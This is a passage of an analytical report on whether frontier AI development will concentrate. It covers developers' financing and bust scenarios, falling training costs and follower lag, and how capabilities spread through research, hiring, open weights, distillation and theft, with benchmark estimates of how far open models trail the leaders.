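OpenAI shows how much outside money a leading developer may need. The estimates below come from a July 2026 presentation, newer press reports and, for 2026 compute spending, earlier testimony by OpenAI's president, so they don't all rest on the same assumptions.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35 billion | $105 billion | about $945 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $50 billion | not published | $856 billion |
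| Cash burn | $45 billion | $40 billion | $278 billion |

The five-year revenue figure assumes that sales grow by the same amount each year between 2027 and 2030, when OpenAI expects $350 billion. The projected burn is only about a third of the compute bill because customers are expected to pay for the rest. Stan points out that partners also finance much of the construction, so the $278 billion is only OpenAI's own gap and its partners have to raise additional money.

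OpenAI had over $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Fakti. If it used $15 billion of that by the end of the year and burned $40 billion in 2027, it would have $45 billion left without raising any more money. To keep to the five-year total, it could then burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. After using up the remaining $45 billion, it would need about $150 billion more, almost twice what Anthropic raised in the largest public offering in history.

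The plan depends heavily on sales in 2027. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion that year and have about $10 billion left. It would have to raise money within months or cut its computing budget. OpenAI has already raised its forecast for 2026 cash burn by about 80% since February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

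Raising money is also harder when a company needs it most. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could raise $150 billion by selling new shares worth 12% of its value. At half that valuation, it would have to sell shares worth 24%, and investors who expect the price to fall further may wait.

Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and private sale of shares raised that to about $237 billion. It owes $69.8 billion on its compute commitments within twelve months, so it could pay that amount three times over without any revenue from customers. But its payments rise steeply after that, and its commitments total about $900 billion.

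### If the money stops

By November 2026, investors were growing nervous. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman noted that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak and that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. He did not claim to know whether AI was a bubble, but he thought a bust would almost surely cause a recession, probably worse than the one that followed the 1990s technology boom. Some companies could still raise money. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

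Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The comparison with railways is common, partly because of the scale of the spending. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is about 3.6% of American output a year, compared with 2.2% for railways between 1870 and 1890. A historian interviewed by Derek Thompson describes crashes in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s, most of which began with the railways. After the last of them, bankers merged many bankrupt lines into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of American track.

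AI could follow a similar sequence. Companies with expensive debt, such as CoreWeave, and smaller developers that have to raise money every year would probably get into trouble before the two leading independent developers, which have a lot of cash. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could then buy data centres, contracts and research teams cheaply. If the bust lasted, even one of the leaders might be for sale. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes a scenario in which slower growth leaves Anthropic unable to meet its compute commitments and forces it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

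Whether a takeover would reduce the number of frontier developers depends on the buyer. If Google bought Anthropic, two leading developers would become one, while a purchase by Apple would leave the number unchanged and give Anthropic a parent with large profits. Amazon would be in between, since it trains its own models but not leading ones. Wheeler's argument is strongest when the buyer is already at the frontier, but competition authorities would be most likely to block those mergers. They might still allow one if the alternative was bankruptcy.

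The opposite could also happen. Leading developers that depend on investors' money would have to cut their research budgets, but the chips they and others had ordered would still exist. Chip rental prices would fall, and followers could train on hardware they couldn't have afforded in the boom. The dot-com crash had a similar effect. Telecom companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and later internet companies used them cheaply. In early December, The Information was already reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, after a year of mostly scarce chips.

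Cheaper chips alone don't narrow the gap, however. Suppose a leader spends $20 billion a year on research and a follower spends $500 million, a ratio of 40 to 1. If rents halve, both can buy twice as much computing and the ratio stays the same. The follower gains on the leader only if the leader cuts its budget by a larger proportion. If the leader's budget fell to $8 billion while the follower's stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 16 to 1. But followers also need funding, and investors may abandon them at the same time as leaders. An index of Chinese AI and chip companies lost 40% in less than four months in 2026, according to Common Dreams. The followers that would gain most are those with income from elsewhere, such as Alibaba, which are already large companies.

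Hardware left over from a bust would also be less useful than old fibre. At the historical rate of depreciation, a chip is worth about 37% of its original price after three years. Buildings and power connections last longer, but hyperscalers would be among the most likely buyers. Long contracts also keep many chips off the market. Anthropic has to pay for most of its capacity whether or not it has customers, so it would probably use the chips for research or sublet them before giving them up.

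Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives a further reason for doubt. In past booms, most of the gains from new infrastructure went to people other than its owners. In AI, the companies that own the data centres can charge everyone who builds on them, and a bust might only consolidate their position. CITP sees open-weight models as a possible exception. Published weights would survive their developers' bankruptcy, but someone would still have to pay to train the next models.

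A government bailout would keep today's leading developers in business and make taxpayers share their losses. Scherer argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that none of the justifications for one has merit. Without a bailout, more developers would fail or be sold. Which policy would leave more developers at the frontier depends on who bought the failed ones, not on whether bailouts are fair.

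A collapse in financing would probably make frontier development more concentrated, at least for some years, because it would remove the developers that depend on investors and spare those with profits from other businesses, which also own most of the chips. More than one developer would probably survive, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could each keep paying for large training runs out of their own income. But if the leaders' spending stopped growing, AGI would probably arrive later, and followers would have longer to reach the same capability with better methods. A collapse could therefore lead to a less concentrated world if it happened while AGI was still many years away, but not if one of the surviving companies already had nearly enough compute to build AGI.

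## Whether cheaper training closes the gap with the leaders

Falling training costs let smaller developers reach a given capability some years after the leader, but they also help the leader advance further. How much the delay matters depends on whether followers need to reach a fixed level of capability or to beat the leader. The length of the delay depends on how fast costs fall, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

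### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues treat training as converting money into computing operations, then operations into performance. The first conversion rate depends on the price and speed of chips, and the second depends on the algorithms. An improvement in either rate lowers the cost of reaching a given capability (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget can achieve (the performance effect).

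The access effect has been large. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

Cheaper training also helps the leader advance. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, imagine a large investor, a small company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large investor is the first to reach some capability X. By the time the small company can afford X, the large investor has the more advanced capability Y. All three eventually reach X, but their ranking stays the same.

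For some uses, a model only has to be good enough. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing, and anyone who reaches that level has caught up for practical purposes. In competitive uses, the value comes from being better than rivals. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, litigation and entertainment, where a slightly better model can win most of the reward. Cheaper training doesn't help a follower much in these uses, because the leader also uses it to stay ahead.

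If AGI means AI that matches skilled humans, a company that wants it for office work needs only that level of capability and loses little when a rival has a better version. But for a developer that wants to outbid rivals in financial markets, or to build the best successor to AGI, success depends on how its system compares with theirs. Many actors could therefore have AGI while one or a few stay well ahead of them.

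Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets and equal access to new methods. Relaxing either assumption favours the leaders. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than outsiders pay. The main change that favours other developers is that some leaders publish their models' weights.

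### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a capability costs C today and the cost of reproducing it falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it costs C ÷ gᵗ. A developer with a fixed budget B can afford it once that equals B, so the wait in years is

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g)

The factor g is the yearly gain from chips multiplied by the yearly gain from algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 1.3 for chips and 3 for algorithms, which makes g 3.9. If the capability costs $1 billion and the budget is $10 million, the wait is ln(100) ÷ ln(3.9), or about 3.4 years.

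| Yearly gain from algorithms | g | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 6-fold | 7.8 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 16-fold | 20.8 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

The 6-fold gain is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The 16-fold gain illustrates faster progress that is still within the paper's range. The rate for chips matters less. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year shortens the first wait for the $10 million developer from 3.4 years to 3.1.

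Because the formula uses a logarithm, each tenfold cut in a developer's budget adds the same number of years to its lag behind the leader. A developer with less money can therefore match the leader's result eventually, but even with very fast progress, one with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be about a year and a half behind. If AGI took an $80 billion training run in 2030, a developer with $8 billion could repeat it between nine months and 1.7 years later.

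The formula also assumes that the follower knows the leader's methods. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. A tenfold improvement that stays secret has the same effect as a tenfold larger budget for the leader, so at the slowest rate in the table it adds 1.7 years to the follower's wait, unless others rediscover it sooner.

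In practice, followers' budgets also grow. If both budgets grow by a factor of s every year and the leader's is always R times larger, the follower's lag stays constant at ln(R) ÷ ln(g × s). Growth in spending shortens this lag because the follower only has to match what the leader spent earlier, when the leader's budget was smaller.

Z.ai's lag provides a rough check on the table. Its spending on research compute in 2024 was about 4% of OpenAI's, so R was about 25. If that ratio has held and both budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, Z.ai should be 17 months behind at the slowest rate in the table, 13 months at the middle rate and 10 months at the fastest. Its actual lag in June 2026 was no more than nine months. Falling costs could explain most of how quickly Z.ai has followed the leaders if algorithms have improved very fast. If they have improved only threefold a year, Z.ai must have either raised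 its spending relative to OpenAI's or saved a lot by copying the leaders.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several similar estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.7-fold a year, halving every 8.4 months. For ImageNet, it fell 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months. Adjusted for cheaper chips, the price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell 3.2-fold a year.

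The agreement is weaker than it looks because each estimate has a wide margin of error. For the language models, the halving time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the example of the $1 billion capability and the $10 million budget, that uncertainty alone means the wait could be anywhere from 2.2 to 5.5 years.

Ho and colleagues measured general capability instead of a single task. They scored 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Then they separated the contribution of compute from that of algorithms with the equation

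score = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement with compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

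That last step makes the answer sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. If k is small, extra compute buys little capability, so algorithms must have produced more of the progress. The first two Llama generations imply that algorithms improved about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so the wait in the example could be anywhere from 1.1 years to more than 17.

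The choice of models also affects the estimate. Ho and colleagues' central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold when they looked at the models that did best for their compute instead of the most capable ones.

Older estimates also cover only pre-training, so they leave out recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, though these models cost more to run. A higher recent figure may therefore reflect faster progress, a broader definition of progress, or both.

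Gundlach and colleagues found that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. They first used the LSTM, the type of network that language researchers used before the transformer, and compared it with a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. On that comparison, algorithms improve by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the rate of improvement is zero. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline counts growth in spending as progress in methods.

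A follower in 2026 would benefit from knowing how much the cost of reproducing a frontier model has recently fallen, but none of these estimates isolates that figure. I would give more weight to 3-fold to 6-fold than to the extremes because most of the central estimates are near that range. Even so, the example can't narrow the wait much beyond about two to four years.

### A gap that widens and then shrinks

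The waiting-time formula does not account for how good the leader is by the time the follower arrives. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader that keeps raising its spending with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. They argue that the meek developer's models will still end up almost as good as the leader's.

They measure performance by loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. From earlier experiments they take the equation

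L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of training operations. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder shrinks slowly, by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute.

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Every year chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold for both of them, and the leader also spends 3.57 times as much as the year before. The equation then gives these results:

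| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's loss above the floor | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At first the leader's extra money buys a big improvement. Later it is so close to the floor that it has almost nothing left to gain, while the meek developer is still improving. If F is the yearly growth in the meek developer's effective compute (3.92) and S is the growth in the leader's spending (3.57), the gap is widest after

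ln[ln(F × S) ÷ ln(F)] ÷ (0.155 × ln S)

years, or about 3.3. The date depends heavily on the exponent. An older estimate, 0.057 instead of 0.155, moves it to about ten years.

However, the meek developer falls further behind in time, by almost half a year every year, even while the gap in loss shrinks. In year 10 its loss equals the leader's from about year 5, and in year 15 it equals the leader's from about year 8. This matters for AGI because the first developer to reach a given loss has more and more time before the other matches it. The model supports the idea that latecomers can do nearly as well in the long run, but it doesn't show that they would get there soon.

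It is also unclear how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson show that scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap in scores would also open and then close. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 80, still only a short paragraph, in year 15.

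The evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, the best have quickly approached the top models on a harder version of MMLU. This reflects the price of using AI, which can fall when a leader compresses its own large model into a cheap one. For training budgets, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had only the sizes of open models as a rough substitute, and by that measure the gap seemed constant or growing. So far, the evidence seems to support convergence in access to AI more than in its development.

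The argument also depends on both developers learning from the same fixed body of human text. A model trained by reinforcement learning, or on data it generates, can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, so the floor of 1.7 no longer limits what the leader can gain. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their result holds in that case. This is a serious limitation because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning.

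### Which measures converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that the same three researchers also worked on, narrows the claim considerably. Whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability.

Fogelson and colleagues consider two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and compare them on any measure that rises smoothly with compute. If the measure has an upper limit, both developers approach it and the gap shrinks to zero. If it has no limit, they prove under mild conditions that the gap disappears only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.7 as compute goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations. For most measures without a limit, the leader's advantage is therefore permanent, and it often grows.

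Many measures that converge have a close relative that doesn't:

| The gap closes | The gap stays or grows |
|---|---|
| Score on a test marked from 0 to 100% | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) |
| Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Length of task that a model completes half the time |
| Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Playing strength, in games where it has no limit |
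| Loss on a fixed body of text | General capability score that rises with the logarithm of compute |

An example with made-up error rates shows how both columns can describe the same two models. The leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and the follower's in 1%, and any mistake ruins the task. On ten-step tasks, they succeed 99% and 90% of the time. The longest tasks they can complete half the time have 693 and 69 steps. If both error rates fall to a tenth, the gap in success rates on ten-step tasks shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 1. But the longest tasks they can complete half the time now have 6,931 and 693 steps, so the gap in task length grows tenfold.

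Fogelson and colleagues apply this to the time horizons published by METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do the task. They assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower's training budget stays where the leader's was when GPT-4 came out. The follower then advances along the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed. At the start of 2030, their formulas give horizons of about 320 hours for the leader and 8 hours for the follower. The leader succeeds on 98% of four-hour tasks and the follower on 65%. Five years later, those success rates are nearly 100% and 97%, while the leader's horizon is about 121,000 hours and the follower's about 217 hours. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates and not forecasts, and the 2035 horizons are far outside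 the range METR has measured.

Even the leader needs far more compute to make its models more reliable. With the exponent from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, so each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes nearly 3 million times. At the growth rates in that paper, the leader would gain a nine about every six years and the follower about every eleven. The leader's advantage would last, but another nine might make little practical difference to most customers, even if it were enormously valuable to a few.

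Chess shows how the gap can close for some goals and persist for others. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who wants to beat humans has enough computing power, but beating the strongest chess program takes more. By the same reasoning, AGI that does ordinary jobs to a fixed standard would probably spread to many developers in time, while AGI that runs research projects lasting years could remain with the few developers that keep spending more.

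The theorem covers only the long run, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues add that some rewards go only to the best model, however small its advantage, as when a government awards a single contract. Secret methods would delay convergence but not prevent it unless shared progress stopped altogether. The theorem also assumes, in the leader's favour, that the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially. That requires revenue to grow with it, and if revenue falls short, the gap in compute may also narrow.

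### Methods that pay off only at large scale

These models mostly assume that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Some methods seem to help only large AI models, in which case the leaders would gain the most from them.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the research behind Josephson's essay. They trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without various methods and calculated each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute needed to reach a given result without the method divided by the compute needed with it. A gain of 2 means the method halves the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means it makes training less efficient.

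| Method | Purpose | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | keeps the network's internal values stable | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | encode the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | makes better use of a chip's memory | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | saves memory by sharing data between parts of the network | 0.67 | 0.93 |
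| Sparse attention | compares each word with fewer others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three methods compute-independent because they help at both model sizes, and the last two compute-dependent because they do badly in the small model and better in the larger one. The results fit these labels only loosely. One model is only about twice the size of the other, and the compute-dependent methods produced no gain in either. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods also fell by almost half in the larger model, so their benefit may depend on scale too, shrinking as models grow.

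They use other researchers' results to estimate much larger gains for two compute-dependent advances: a factor of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Layer normalisation and rotary embeddings each give a gain of about 1.7. The upper estimate for mixture-of-experts models comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differed in many other ways.

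Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured how the transformer's advantage changes with scale. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their transformer to reach a modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that all the methods they considered had together made training 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit grows with compute. In small models, everything they tested produced less than a tenfold gain in total.

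I wouldn't rely on the 88%, because it extrapolates far beyond their largest model, which had 29 million parameters, and they concede that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTM. But the transformer's advantage grows within the range they tested, so the benefit of at least one very important method clearly depends on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones. This is true of small developers that train small models, but less true of followers that want to reproduce a frontier model, because the saving depends on which capability they reproduce. Suppose a new method gives no benefit at 10²⁵ operations but a tenfold gain at 10²⁷. A developer limited to 10²⁵ operations gains nothing. But a follower that wants to match last year's leading model, which took 10²⁷ operations with the old method, now needs only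 10²⁶. The leader can still use 10²⁷ operations with the new method and pull further ahead. Such methods therefore don't help the smallest developers, but they do help followers with at least about a tenth of the leader's compute.

Access to chips affects who discovers better methods. A researcher who tested sparse attention only on a 50-million-parameter model would have rejected it, because it doubled the compute required at that size. Developers with enough chips for larger experiments are more likely to notice that such a method works, and can then decide whether to publish it.

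If algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute, followers would benefit less than one might expect if the leaders' spending stopped growing, because the cost of a given capability would also fall more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at very small scales, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the developer with $10 million would wait almost nine years for the $1 billion capability instead of 3.4.

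## How capabilities spread from the leaders to others

The waiting times calculated above assume that a follower can learn the leader's methods. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, made a similar assumption when she described a future in which a very large number of people could build AGI. She observed that large organisations made most of the progress but smaller teams followed closely with far fewer resources, and she doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret. In 2026 followers are still close behind, but there are only a few, and the leading developers and the US government have begun to obstruct some of the ways they learn.

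| Channel | What a follower gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | methods, and proof that something can work | leaders publish less than they did |
| Staff who change employer | unpublished methods and practical know-how | leaders pay more |
| Open-weight releases | a working model to run, adapt and study | developers can keep the next model closed |
| Distillation | training data written by a better model | blocked accounts, hidden reasoning, withheld models |
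| Theft | anything up to a complete model | the victim's security |

### Published research and staff

A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that followers gain a lot just from learning that something is possible, because they then put serious effort into it. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks about four months later. R1 may have used a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

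The leaders now disclose little about how they train their models, while some followers still publish a great deal. DeepSeek, for example, described a way to save memory when a model handles long texts and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Leading developers read such papers, so published research increasingly helps them as well as their followers.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when researchers change jobs. Helen Toner, who runs CSET, told American senators that a valuable training method may fit in a few sentences, or even one, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads to their next employer (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI, for example. But researchers also move to the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career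 researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A rich company that trails the leaders can outbid them for staff. Meta hired heavily for its new laboratory before its recovery in 2026, which fits the idea that staff bring methods with them, though Meta also had plenty of chips. There is no clear sign that capabilities will stop spreading through hiring, but this mostly helps companies that can pay.

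### Open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights later that month, according to Quartz (2026). Moonshot claimed that only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were better overall. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They thought that nobody had used DeepSeek's earlier model, R1, for economically valuable work.

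Continued access to model weights depends on company decisions, and companies often reverse them. After R1's release, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights.

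### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A follower can also distill a rival's model by sending it many prompts and training on the answers, though this usually breaches the rival's terms of service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three distillation campaigns. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread their traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic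 to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly distilling its models through 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

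It is unclear how much all this helped. Epoch AI estimates that distillation might cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence comes partly from experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also can't replace a follower's own reinforcement learning.

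Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and its own numbers don't fit it very well. Epoch estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected just over 1 billion, less than the 4 billion that one distillation of R1 required. Yet DeepSeek matched or beat MiniMax on most measures of capability. DeepSeek may have had other accounts that Anthropic missed, and a little well-chosen data can be more useful than a lot of ordinary data.

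Anthropic has since built programs that recognise suspicious patterns of use, tightened the checks on accounts for education, research and start-ups, and begun sharing information with other developers. The measures seem to be partly working. In the Reuters report carried by The Business Times, unnamed sources said that better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot too. Toner points out that stricter controls can also block legitimate customers.

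### Theft

A stolen model would save a follower the whole cost of training it. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so smuggling them out would be difficult but not impossible. The cases Toner describes involve secrets other than weights. In 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its methods. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage, largely over designs for Google's AI chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading developers.

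Nobody outside the companies can tell whether theft is becoming easier, because successful thieves have no reason to disclose it. A 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND found many weaknesses that developers could fix immediately, and others that would take years of investment to fix.

### How far behind the followers are

Published estimates of the lag range from three to ten months, depending on what the tests measure.

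| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4–5 months |
| AISI's long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | about 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
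| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The first two figures come from comparing open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI reports that the gap in scores was about 7 points in the earlier period and 8 points in the later one, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 illustrates how imprecise these averages are. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at release and seven months behind by June. The lag grows until the next open model appears, so its measured length depends on the date of measurement. The confidence interval for K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. An increase in the average lag from three months to four is therefore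 weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

The private and public benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark. For each test, the team sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. Based on about 110 of these intervals, the gap seems to have been smallest when R1 was released in January 2025 and to have grown since.

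The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

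AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the leaders in hacking even when new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range, although AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such tests.

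### What the lag leaves out

Some differences in reliability appear only on long tasks. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. Either failure would matter to a company that wants to hand over whole projects to AI.

Developers may also train for the tests. The lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long as on public ones, which would be expected if followers had practised on the published questions. But *How far behind are open models* mentions errors that could exaggerate the lag on private tests. Researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the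 closed models' scores.

All these measurements start when a leader releases a model. If the leader has already used it internally for three months, a measured lag of four months means an actual lag of seven. The lag is also a poor guide to how good the leader's best model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that.

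### Whether leaders can lengthen the lag

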